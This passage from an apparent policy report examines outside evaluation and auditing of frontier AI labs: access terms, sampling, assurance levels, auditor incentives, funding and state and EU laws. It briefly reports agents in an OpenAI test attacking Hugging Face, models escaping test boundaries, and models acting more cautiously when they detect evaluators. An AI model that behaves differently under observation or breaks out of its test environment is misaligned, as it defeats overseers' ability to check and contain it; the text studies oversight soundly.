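Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the "final say on much of what is being investigated". The published terms do not give OpenAI the right to suppress findings it does not like. Apollo's terms rule out redacting or withholding something merely because it is unfavourable, and Transluce has editorial control over its report.

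But OpenAI can still make an unfavorable finding much less convincing. Suppose Apollo concludes that a training run rewarded deception. Apollo can publish that conclusion, but OpenAI could remove the transcripts that prove it if they contain confidential information. Apollo could then say that the redaction makes the claim harder for readers to judge. If the evidence came from a conversation with an engineer, Apollo would need to have OpenAI formally confirm it or establish it another way. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal.

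Transluce faces a stricter limit. It will test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it cannot publish any results about such models. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was not meant for release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it would have to leave the finding out of its public report. The finding would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted version. The committee can act on it, but a rating body that depends on published reports could not lower OpenAI's grade in response.

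The categories for redaction also differ. Anthropic's are narrow, whereas almost everything an embedded evaluator learns could count as "non-public information" under Transluce's terms. Still, Transluce's November terms improve on OpenAI's agreement for the monitoring review in the summer. In that review, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Transluce can at least say publicly when restrictions have meaningfully affected its conclusions.

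### The pledge, the dismissals and the size of the teams

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The November agreements fall well short of that, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the staff messaging tool. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not pre-approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

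Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let credible outsiders in, but he insists that it has not met Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge, which may mean the company is backing away from it. Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, should involve broader and deeper access and will be a good test of whether OpenAI is backing away.

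An approved list of interviewees is a bigger problem if other employees are afraid to talk. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company fired them for how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his characterisation and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors.

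The two accounts are partly compatible, because talking to an evaluator could itself break a confidentiality policy. An outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and the reasons for the decision to tell whether OpenAI punished careless handling of secrets or useful candour. But the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators whichever account is right. Evaluators can offer some protection by interviewing employees privately, but they cannot stop an employer from firing someone.

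Other critics think the teams are too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and a process built on decades of experience. He expects six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while other things go unreviewed.

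Krell is right that six people cannot read everything, but they may not have to if they can choose what to read. Suppose 2% of a company's internal agent sessions involve a serious violation. If evaluators pick 100 sessions at random, the chance that they find at least one violation is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%

Reviewers who check a sample of sessions can find a violation only if they recognise it. If the company picks the sessions, their chance of finding one could be close to zero. Random samples are much worse at finding rare violations than common ones. If one session in 10,000 involves a violation, 100 random sessions have about a 1% chance of including one. A small team could therefore find common failures and test whether a company's monitoring works, but it could not vouch that nothing catastrophic had happened.

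### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Evaluators may need information that developers consider crucial intellectual property, because some of it is relevant to a model's risks. An evaluator may also work for competing developers, as METR does for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Apollo's article distinguishes bulk data from algorithmic ideas. Training data and large collections of model outputs are valuable mainly in bulk, so evaluators can study them on the developer's computers while the developer limits how much leaves the system. An algorithmic idea may be short enough for an evaluator to remember, so developers usually rely on a non-disclosure agreement, which is weaker protection. They can also start by sharing older training runs whose secrets have lost some of their value. Anthropic also restricts access within METR, according to Clubic, so that even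 METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need privacy too, because a developer could use their unpublished test questions to prepare its model. This is a particular concern for a rating body that runs the same test on nine companies.

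Experience so far suggests that a public report can still be useful when some information is withheld. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report and found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance. It also persuaded Anthropic to summarise some of the missing information. But this was one report from one cooperative company, and the findings were mostly favourable to Anthropic.

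The security objection is that each outsider given access to a model could steal it or let it escape. OpenAI reported in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests run by two outside partners. Those incidents are a good reason for strict rules about where tests take place, but a weak reason to keep outsiders away, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in OpenAI's own test. Evaluators can work on the developer's premises without taking a copy of the model, as METR and Redwood did in the summer on OpenAI devices that never left the building. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines safeguards for remote evaluations that go beyond querying a model.

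Cost is harder to dismiss, at least for a rating body. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, to investigate a single incident. At that rate, similar investigations at all nine companies in the AI Safety Index would require about $3.6 million for computing alone. Six embedded evaluators per company would mean 54 people, whereas the index has a panel of seven volunteers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that rising computing costs and the pace of AI development were already straining evaluators. A rating body could save money by relying on assessments by METR or Apollo, but only if those assessments cover every company it grades and use similar methods.

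For developers, the most expensive part of an evaluation may be a delayed launch. Apollo argues that examining a training run avoids this delay because evaluators can work while training continues, whereas a test of the final model has to wait until the model is nearly finished. If the evaluators find a problem, though, the developer may still need to delay the launch.

### The least a rating body would need

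A rating body does not need everything an employee can see. It does not need customer data or its own copy of a model's weights, and it can usually do without a full description of the architecture. To grade how safely a company makes release decisions, it would need at least these rights at every company it grades:

- to read the company's unredacted risk assessments and the test results behind them, including for models that only staff use
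- to test those models with and without their safeguards, before wide internal use as well as before public release
- to choose its own samples of training records, internal logs and incident reports
- to interview staff of its own choice in private, without the company punishing them for it
- to publish its grade without approval, and to say what the company refused to show or removed

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow some of this, including private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also shows how such access could inform a rating. It drew on internal models and information that companies shared, and METR designed the exercise to assess companies periodically instead of waiting for public releases.

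Who chooses the samples and interviewees probably matters more than how deep the access goes. A company can open its most sensitive training run to outsiders and still hide its worst problem if it selects the run and the engineers who explain it. A rating body with shallower access could still find the problem if the company could not predict where the rating body would look.

No company has granted a rating body all of these rights, and a company that grants access can later narrow or end it. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR said its work depends on strong relationships with companies. It knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and it acknowledged that this concern influenced some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation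 covered, and METR did not examine earlier incidents during training.

If the law required companies to give evaluators access, a refusal could bring a penalty rather than just a mention in a report. Evaluators would have less reason to worry about whether they would be invited back. They could also demand the same evidence from every company, including those that ignore surveys, which would make the grades easier to compare. The European Commission already has a legal right to demand access to some models, but a private rating body does not.

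Forcing companies to give access could also make them less forthcoming. OpenAI planned to host METR's investigators on site for two days, then invited them back twice and gave them more complete data after they pointed out gaps. A company that was only obeying the law might hand over the minimum, or stop writing down things that could embarrass it later. So a law on access would also need to specify which records developers must keep, and for how long.

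## What would make its audits trustworthy?

A rating body with access can see the evidence, but most of it is confidential, so readers have to take the body's conclusions on trust. An audit gives them reasons to trust those conclusions, because the auditor works to a standard set in advance, follows a plan for choosing what to examine, states how much assurance the result provides, and may face liability if the opinion is false.

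A developer might promise to test every model for hacking skills before its staff may use it. An assessor with good access could read some records and report that nothing looked wrong. An auditor would first define what counts as keeping the promise: which tests, on which version of the model, finished by when, and approved by whom. Otherwise the developer and the auditor could later argue over whether a test of an earlier version was good enough.

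The sampling plan determines how far the auditor can generalise. Suppose an auditor picks 100 internal agent sessions at random and finds no violations. The true rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no violations about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 3,000 sessions without a violation.

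Liability gives auditors something to lose, but it can also scare them away. Brundage and colleagues point out that audit firms have far less money than the developers they would examine, so they might refuse to audit the riskiest systems. A developer could also sue over an honest opinion that hurt its share price. The paper recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, but warns against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm the audit should have caught.

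### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent safety audits, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). He and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are their rough estimates.

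| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor examines | What it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, queried from outside; some internal documents; key staff | Standard tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that only expert testers can draw out; practices that differ from the documents; concealment |
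| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions; staff from several departments | The developer followed its release rule for this model, and its test results hold up when repeated | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; records of computing use; any system or decision the auditor asks about | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
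| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, by several independent teams | The developer complied, even assuming it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The most important difference between the levels is how they treat dishonesty. An AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's word. An AAL-2 auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Only the top two levels are designed to catch deliberate concealment, and the authors think neither is feasible yet. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

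People who don't know an audit's level of assurance could easily read too much into a favourable opinion. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with an "expectations gap", because the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees there was no fraud.

An accurate opinion can also quickly go out of date, for example if the developer relaxes a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each opinion to state the version and settings it covers, and to lapse when either changes. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

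They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. The work listed in METR's *Updates* for that year is narrower, and includes reviews of individual sections of Anthropic's risk reports and three-week tests of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. METR's embedded team at Anthropic may stay long enough, and talk to enough people, to reach AAL-2, but its work will be an audit only if the team measures its findings against a standard.

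Nobody has tested whether, at any of the four levels, two teams would reach the same conclusion about the same company, although the paper recommends measuring this. Several of its authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain business if the proposal succeeds. The developers and governments that would pay for the audits should therefore examine the levels independently, though this conflict of interest is no reason to reject the proposal.

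### An experiment with auditors' incentives

A thorough audit is of little use if the auditor has a reason to misreport the result. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this system in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

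The researchers then ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules. These plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, and in the second year auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly under the new ones, so the difference did not come from hiring better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

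The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, approved the changes and had people on the study team. The board could also punish the plants, which gave them a reason to clean up once auditors began reporting truthfully.

### What carries over to a handful of developers

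The central payment pool should carry over best to AI developers, because an auditor paid from a pool gains no income by pleasing those it audits, whether there are nine developers or 473 plants.

Random assignment would be weaker. If four auditors each had an equal chance of drawing a given developer every year, any one of them would have a 58% chance of drawing that developer at least once in three years (1 − 0.75³), so auditors and developers would keep meeting. A lenient report would not improve an auditor's chance of drawing the developer again, which is the main point of the rule. But the auditor might still want the developer's goodwill for other reasons, such as research access or a future job.

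Many AI evaluators specialise, so they are also less interchangeable than people who measure chimney emissions. If only one qualified organisation can assess biological risks, it will get every such assignment.

The small number of AI companies makes auditor independence difficult even without random assignment. Rules in other fields often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that examined all nine companies in the AI Safety Index for equal fees would get 11% from each. If three auditors divided the nine equally, each would get a third of its fees from each client. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors with plenty of other business.

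Back-checks could work well for some findings. Instead of repeating whole audits, a second team could recheck a fifth of the findings in every audit by repeating a test on the same model or rereading the same logs. But Gujarat's engineers could measure a physical quantity and compare it with a legal limit, whereas no instrument can measure the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe.

### What happened when private grades gained legal force

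Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, are a warning for anyone who wants safety ratings to carry legal weight. Regulation let these private opinions affect who could buy a bond and on what terms. In 1936, US bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the agencies' manuals classed as speculative. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds with good grades from "nationally recognized" agencies.

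The agencies originally sold their grades to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging bond issuers instead, so the issuers who needed a good grade also chose and paid the agency that gave it.

This arrangement failed badly with securities that banks made from home loans. A bank that disliked one agency's preliminary view could go to another, and a few banks supplied much of the agencies' business. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had given its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of those securities.

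Fees were only one cause of the rating agencies' faulty ratings. The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and the newer products had little history to test the models against. AI auditors will also have little history to test their methods against, so paying them differently would not be enough to make their opinions reliable.

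In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. It also created an SEC office to examine each rating agency every year and tightened the rules on conflicts of interest. The Act made rating agencies liable, like other experts, for ratings quoted in the documents that issuers give to investors, so the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. SEC rules required those documents to include ratings for certain securities, so the market for new securities of that kind stalled, and the SEC almost immediately waived the requirement. Brundage and colleagues fear that AI auditors would react as the rating agencies did.

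Congress also considered a board that would assign rating agencies to some securities, much as the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors. It ordered a study instead, and the SEC never adopted the idea. Issuers still mostly choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers are volunteers, so they do not have this conflict today. They could develop it if a law required every developer to obtain a grade but let each one choose who grades it.

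### Who pays AI evaluators?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC in October 2026, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Funding sources vary a lot between evaluators.

METR is funded by donations and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, and discloses any conflicts it cannot remove. However, it accepts substantial free use of the companies' models, so a developer could make its work harder by cutting off access.

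Donors can have conflicts too. In September, Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* described a claim that METR gets money from philanthropies linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation holds shares in Anthropic. Protos had not verified the claim. METR's public list of supporters includes neither of the two philanthropies, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete. Moskovitz said he does not benefit personally from the shares. As METR summarises it, its donation rule covers developers' employees but not their shareholders, which is a gap even if the claim is wrong. Publishing a full list of large donors, with their holdings in AI companies, would help settle such questions.

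Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in one of these organisations must stay out of its evaluation. These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular result, but Apollo may still want the developer to hire it again.

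Vals, a commercial testing company founded in 2024, also charges the developers whose models it tests. According to Inc. Russia, it has raised $40 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz, and its staff has grown from eight to 25 in less than a year. Its co-founder compares the arrangement to students paying to sit the SAT, the American university entrance exam. But one student's fee is a negligible part of the exam's income, whereas a company that tests frontier models has few potential customers and could lose significant income if one left.

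| Who pays | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Apollo, Vals | Funding grows with the amount of work | The evaluator may soften findings to get hired again |
| Donors | METR | No fee from the company under examination | Donors may have their own interests, and can stop giving |
| All developers, through a levy | None in frontier AI | No developer can reward or punish its own auditor | Somebody needs the authority to collect the money and assign the work |
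| The state | UK AI Security Institute | Income does not depend on developers or donors | Political pressure, and difficulty matching the industry's pay |

A levy comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, and it need not be large. At the estimated minimum of $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of nine developers would cost $9 million a year. If the levy were voluntary, however, the developers with the most to hide could decline to pay. State funding avoids this problem, and the UK institute already has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. But a government also has an interest in the result if it wants its own AI industry to succeed or buys that industry's models for the military.

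Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these models, though they want progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026. They also suggest that insurers could pay for audits, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. That would work only for risks insurers are willing to cover, and some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI.

### Too few auditors, and too close to the companies

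Hiring probably now constrains METR more than money does. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR needs people who understand the latest safety research, so it competes for them with the companies it assesses.

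At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, including 15 to 20 at Apollo and 21 to 50 at METR. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. By that standard, even METR would struggle to staff several full audits at once.

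The shortage makes it harder to keep auditors and companies apart. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. Somebody who leaves OpenAI should not immediately lead an audit of it, and an auditor should not be negotiating for a job with the company they are auditing. But a long ban would exclude many of the people who understand these systems best. As a compromise, they suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such ties. They also recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs.

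Friendliness between evaluators and company staff may be harder to regulate than share ownership. Chiodo worries that embedded evaluators will get a desk, go to staff drinks and find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would reduce this risk, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works, and there are few people to rotate.

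The supply of auditors can grow in the longer run. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics and graduate students, and accrediting auditors in specialities such as biosecurity. They also want a body modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would inspect AI auditors, and could repeat a sample of audits and withdraw accreditation from firms whose work proved unreliable. It should also check that auditors can protect what they learn. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

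### Can anyone audit safety without an agreed standard?

Critics can reasonably object that all of this is premature, because nobody has agreed what a safe frontier model is. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed rules, but AI auditors have no comparable rules, and their tests are unreliable. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research added that it is very difficult to get results that mean much outside the test settings.

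The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR and Transluce, has published a standard for evaluators called AEF-1. It covers matters such as disclosing conflicts of interest, limits on access and restrictions on publication. But an evaluator can fully comply with AEF-1 and still have no agreed measure of whether the developer's model is safe enough.

The best reply is that many important claims are about what a company did, and an auditor can check those against the company's own promises or the law. With the right access, an auditor could establish now:

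- whether the company ran the tests it reported, and finished them before release
- whether the model it tested was the one it released, with the same safeguards
- whether the people named in its safety framework approved the release, and what warnings they had seen
- whether it investigated incidents within its own deadlines
- whether its published summary fairly reflects the internal report

Even before anyone solves the science of AI safety, these checks would catch a developer that skipped a test, secretly changed a model after testing it, or ignored its own release rule.

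Auditors cannot yet confirm that a model lacks a dangerous ability or hidden goals, that its safeguards will defeat every determined attacker, or that the chance of catastrophe is below a given number. A model's answers may also depend on who is testing it. According to Krywko, Transluce found in August that models gave slightly more cautious answers when they identified the user as an employee of an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed this identification in their written reasoning, but newer ones do not. Chiodo wants auditors to sample models' behaviour when the models show no sign of detecting a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use do not help anticipate new problems.

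Auditors can verify some claims only in part. An auditor can confirm that a filter blocked 95% of a particular set of malicious requests, but cannot promise that it will block 95% of the requests attackers invent next year. The audit opinion should therefore state the test and the result, and avoid calling the model "safe".

Procedural audits have a serious weakness, because a company can pass by promising very little. It could follow a weak safety framework fully and still manage its risks badly. A promise to act "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a commitment to a measurable threshold. A rating body could partly correct for this by grading the promises as well as compliance with them, and by giving no credit for promises that an auditor cannot test.

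## Which laws require audits or punish broken safety promises?

A rating body can lower a developer's rating for making a weak safety promise or breaking a strong one, but it cannot fine the developer for either. Since January 2026, California has been able to seek penalties from large developers that break their promises. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will also require annual audits. None of the three states can penalise a developer merely because its promises are weak.

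### How a promise becomes a duty

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, and sets a penalty for failing to comply with it. California and New York use almost the same wording. The company still writes the rules, but the state attorney general can sue it for breaking them.

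Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release any model that completes more than half of a set of hacking tasks, unless the model's safeguards block 95% of malicious requests. A new model completes 60% of the tasks, and its safeguards block only 90% of the requests. Under the statute, releasing the model would be a violation and not just an embarrassment.

But the developer could first raise its threshold from half of the tasks to 70%, and nobody outside the company would have to approve the change. Under the Illinois law, the company has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, so it could release the model before explaining why the threshold changed. By the time of release, it would have to publish a report on the model, including the steps it took to follow its framework, and an attentive reader might notice the new threshold.

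A developer can also write a lenient framework from the start. The Illinois law requires a framework to cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. But it does not set the thresholds or specify how good the safeguards must be, so a company could cover all ten topics without committing to hold back any model.

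The laws may encourage developers to make vague promises, which are harder to sue over. There is no clear sign of this yet. The Future of Life Institute found that five American developers issued fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, although the leading companies also weakened their pause pledges. Developers can also keep their boldest promises in a separate voluntary policy, which the duty to comply would not cover. They would still have to avoid misleading the public about how they manage catastrophic risk.

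### The three state laws compared

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations | Same | Same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
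| What they must report to the state | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours; summaries of risks from internal use | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services handles filings | Attorney general; the state emergency management agency handles filings |
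| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

According to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, these laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in their states, which includes practically every major developer in the world. Only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold when the law firm wrote, but it cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

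A company below the revenue threshold that trains an equally powerful model must still publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. But in both New York and Illinois, the million-dollar penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company does not face them if it ignores those duties.

New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement covers only details such as the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing authority, the state gets no power to refuse it because a model is unsafe. A company that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

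Most of the stricter proposals did not make it into these laws. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 itself took a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. A summary by the legislation tracker LegiPlex shows that a draft of SB 53 required annual independent audits, but the final law does not.

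Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with private assessors, but neither would have required AI developers to undergo audits. SB 813 proposed voluntary certification by private bodies that the state would designate. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. AB 1405 regulated only AI auditors. It proposed that they enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them.

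### The ban that New York dropped

New York's legislature originally went much further than California's. According to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), the bill passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical ...". Critical harm included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, according to the National Law Review.

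This ban would have closed the loophole for lenient frameworks, because a court would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable, whatever thresholds the company had chosen for itself. An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have let the attorney general seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It defined deployment to include using a model as well as offering it to others, with exceptions for training and testing, so the ban could have covered some internal use.

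The ban had weaknesses too. "Unreasonable" is hard to define when experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and a developer could not have known in advance how a judge would rule. The attorney general would also have needed evidence about a model in time to block its release.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the original article with one that closely follows California's law. The new text drops the ban on unsafe releases and does not require audits. It now defines deployment as making a model available to a third party.

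New York did keep one way to strengthen its law over time. The new office may write rules to carry out the act and can consider requiring more reports from developers, such as information after a serious incident. But these powers mostly concern information, and the act does not expressly let the office set a minimum safety standard.

### What the Illinois auditor can see

The Illinois bill passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and became law in July. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The law firm Akerman had pointed out that California and New York lacked a clear way to check whether developers follow their frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*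 (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work.

The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and reports, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. The audit therefore covers many of the procedural questions that auditors can already answer, such as whether the company ran a promised test before release, but not whether the framework is strict enough.

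Auditors get a legal right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. This is more than any rating body has. The developer can make auditors read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking, but these restrictions do not entitle it to withhold evidence.

The law gives the auditor access to materials but does not mention private interviews with staff. It prohibits developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but the auditor is not on that list. After the disputed dismissals at OpenAI, staff elsewhere might want clearer protection before they talk to an auditor.

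Illinois also lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest form of bribery but, unlike the rules tested in Gujarat, they let a company drop an auditor for being too strict. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is uncertain whether an evaluator that accepts large amounts of free computing from a developer could audit that developer.

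The state may see less than the auditor. The developer must send the attorney general and the emergency management agency a copy of the audit report, but can first remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. The attorney general could presumably obtain the full version in a lawsuit, but would first have to suspect a violation from the redacted one.

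### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes in detail how a company can meet these requirements.

Under its chapter on safety and security, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to running their own tests. There are two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip outside testing if it looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty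 when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a lot because there are so few qualified evaluators.

After a model's release, the code's signatories also give outside evaluators free access to it for research, including versions with fewer safeguards, and promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish their findings.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. None of the Chinese developers in the AI Safety Index had signed by then.

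The AI Act's duties apply to providers whether or not they sign the voluntary code. A signatory can show that it complies with the law by following the code, and loses this easiest defence if it ignores the code. Meta, which did not sign, has to show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict or recall models.

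The code goes beyond the US state laws by committing signatories to proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. They write the criteria themselves, as American developers do, but they must send their framework to the Commission's AI Office, which can challenge it as inadequate. The public may see less of it, because signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where this helps manage the risks. Mistral's lack of a published framework in mid-2026 therefore does not prove that it broke the code.

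### The FRONTIER Act and the threat to state laws

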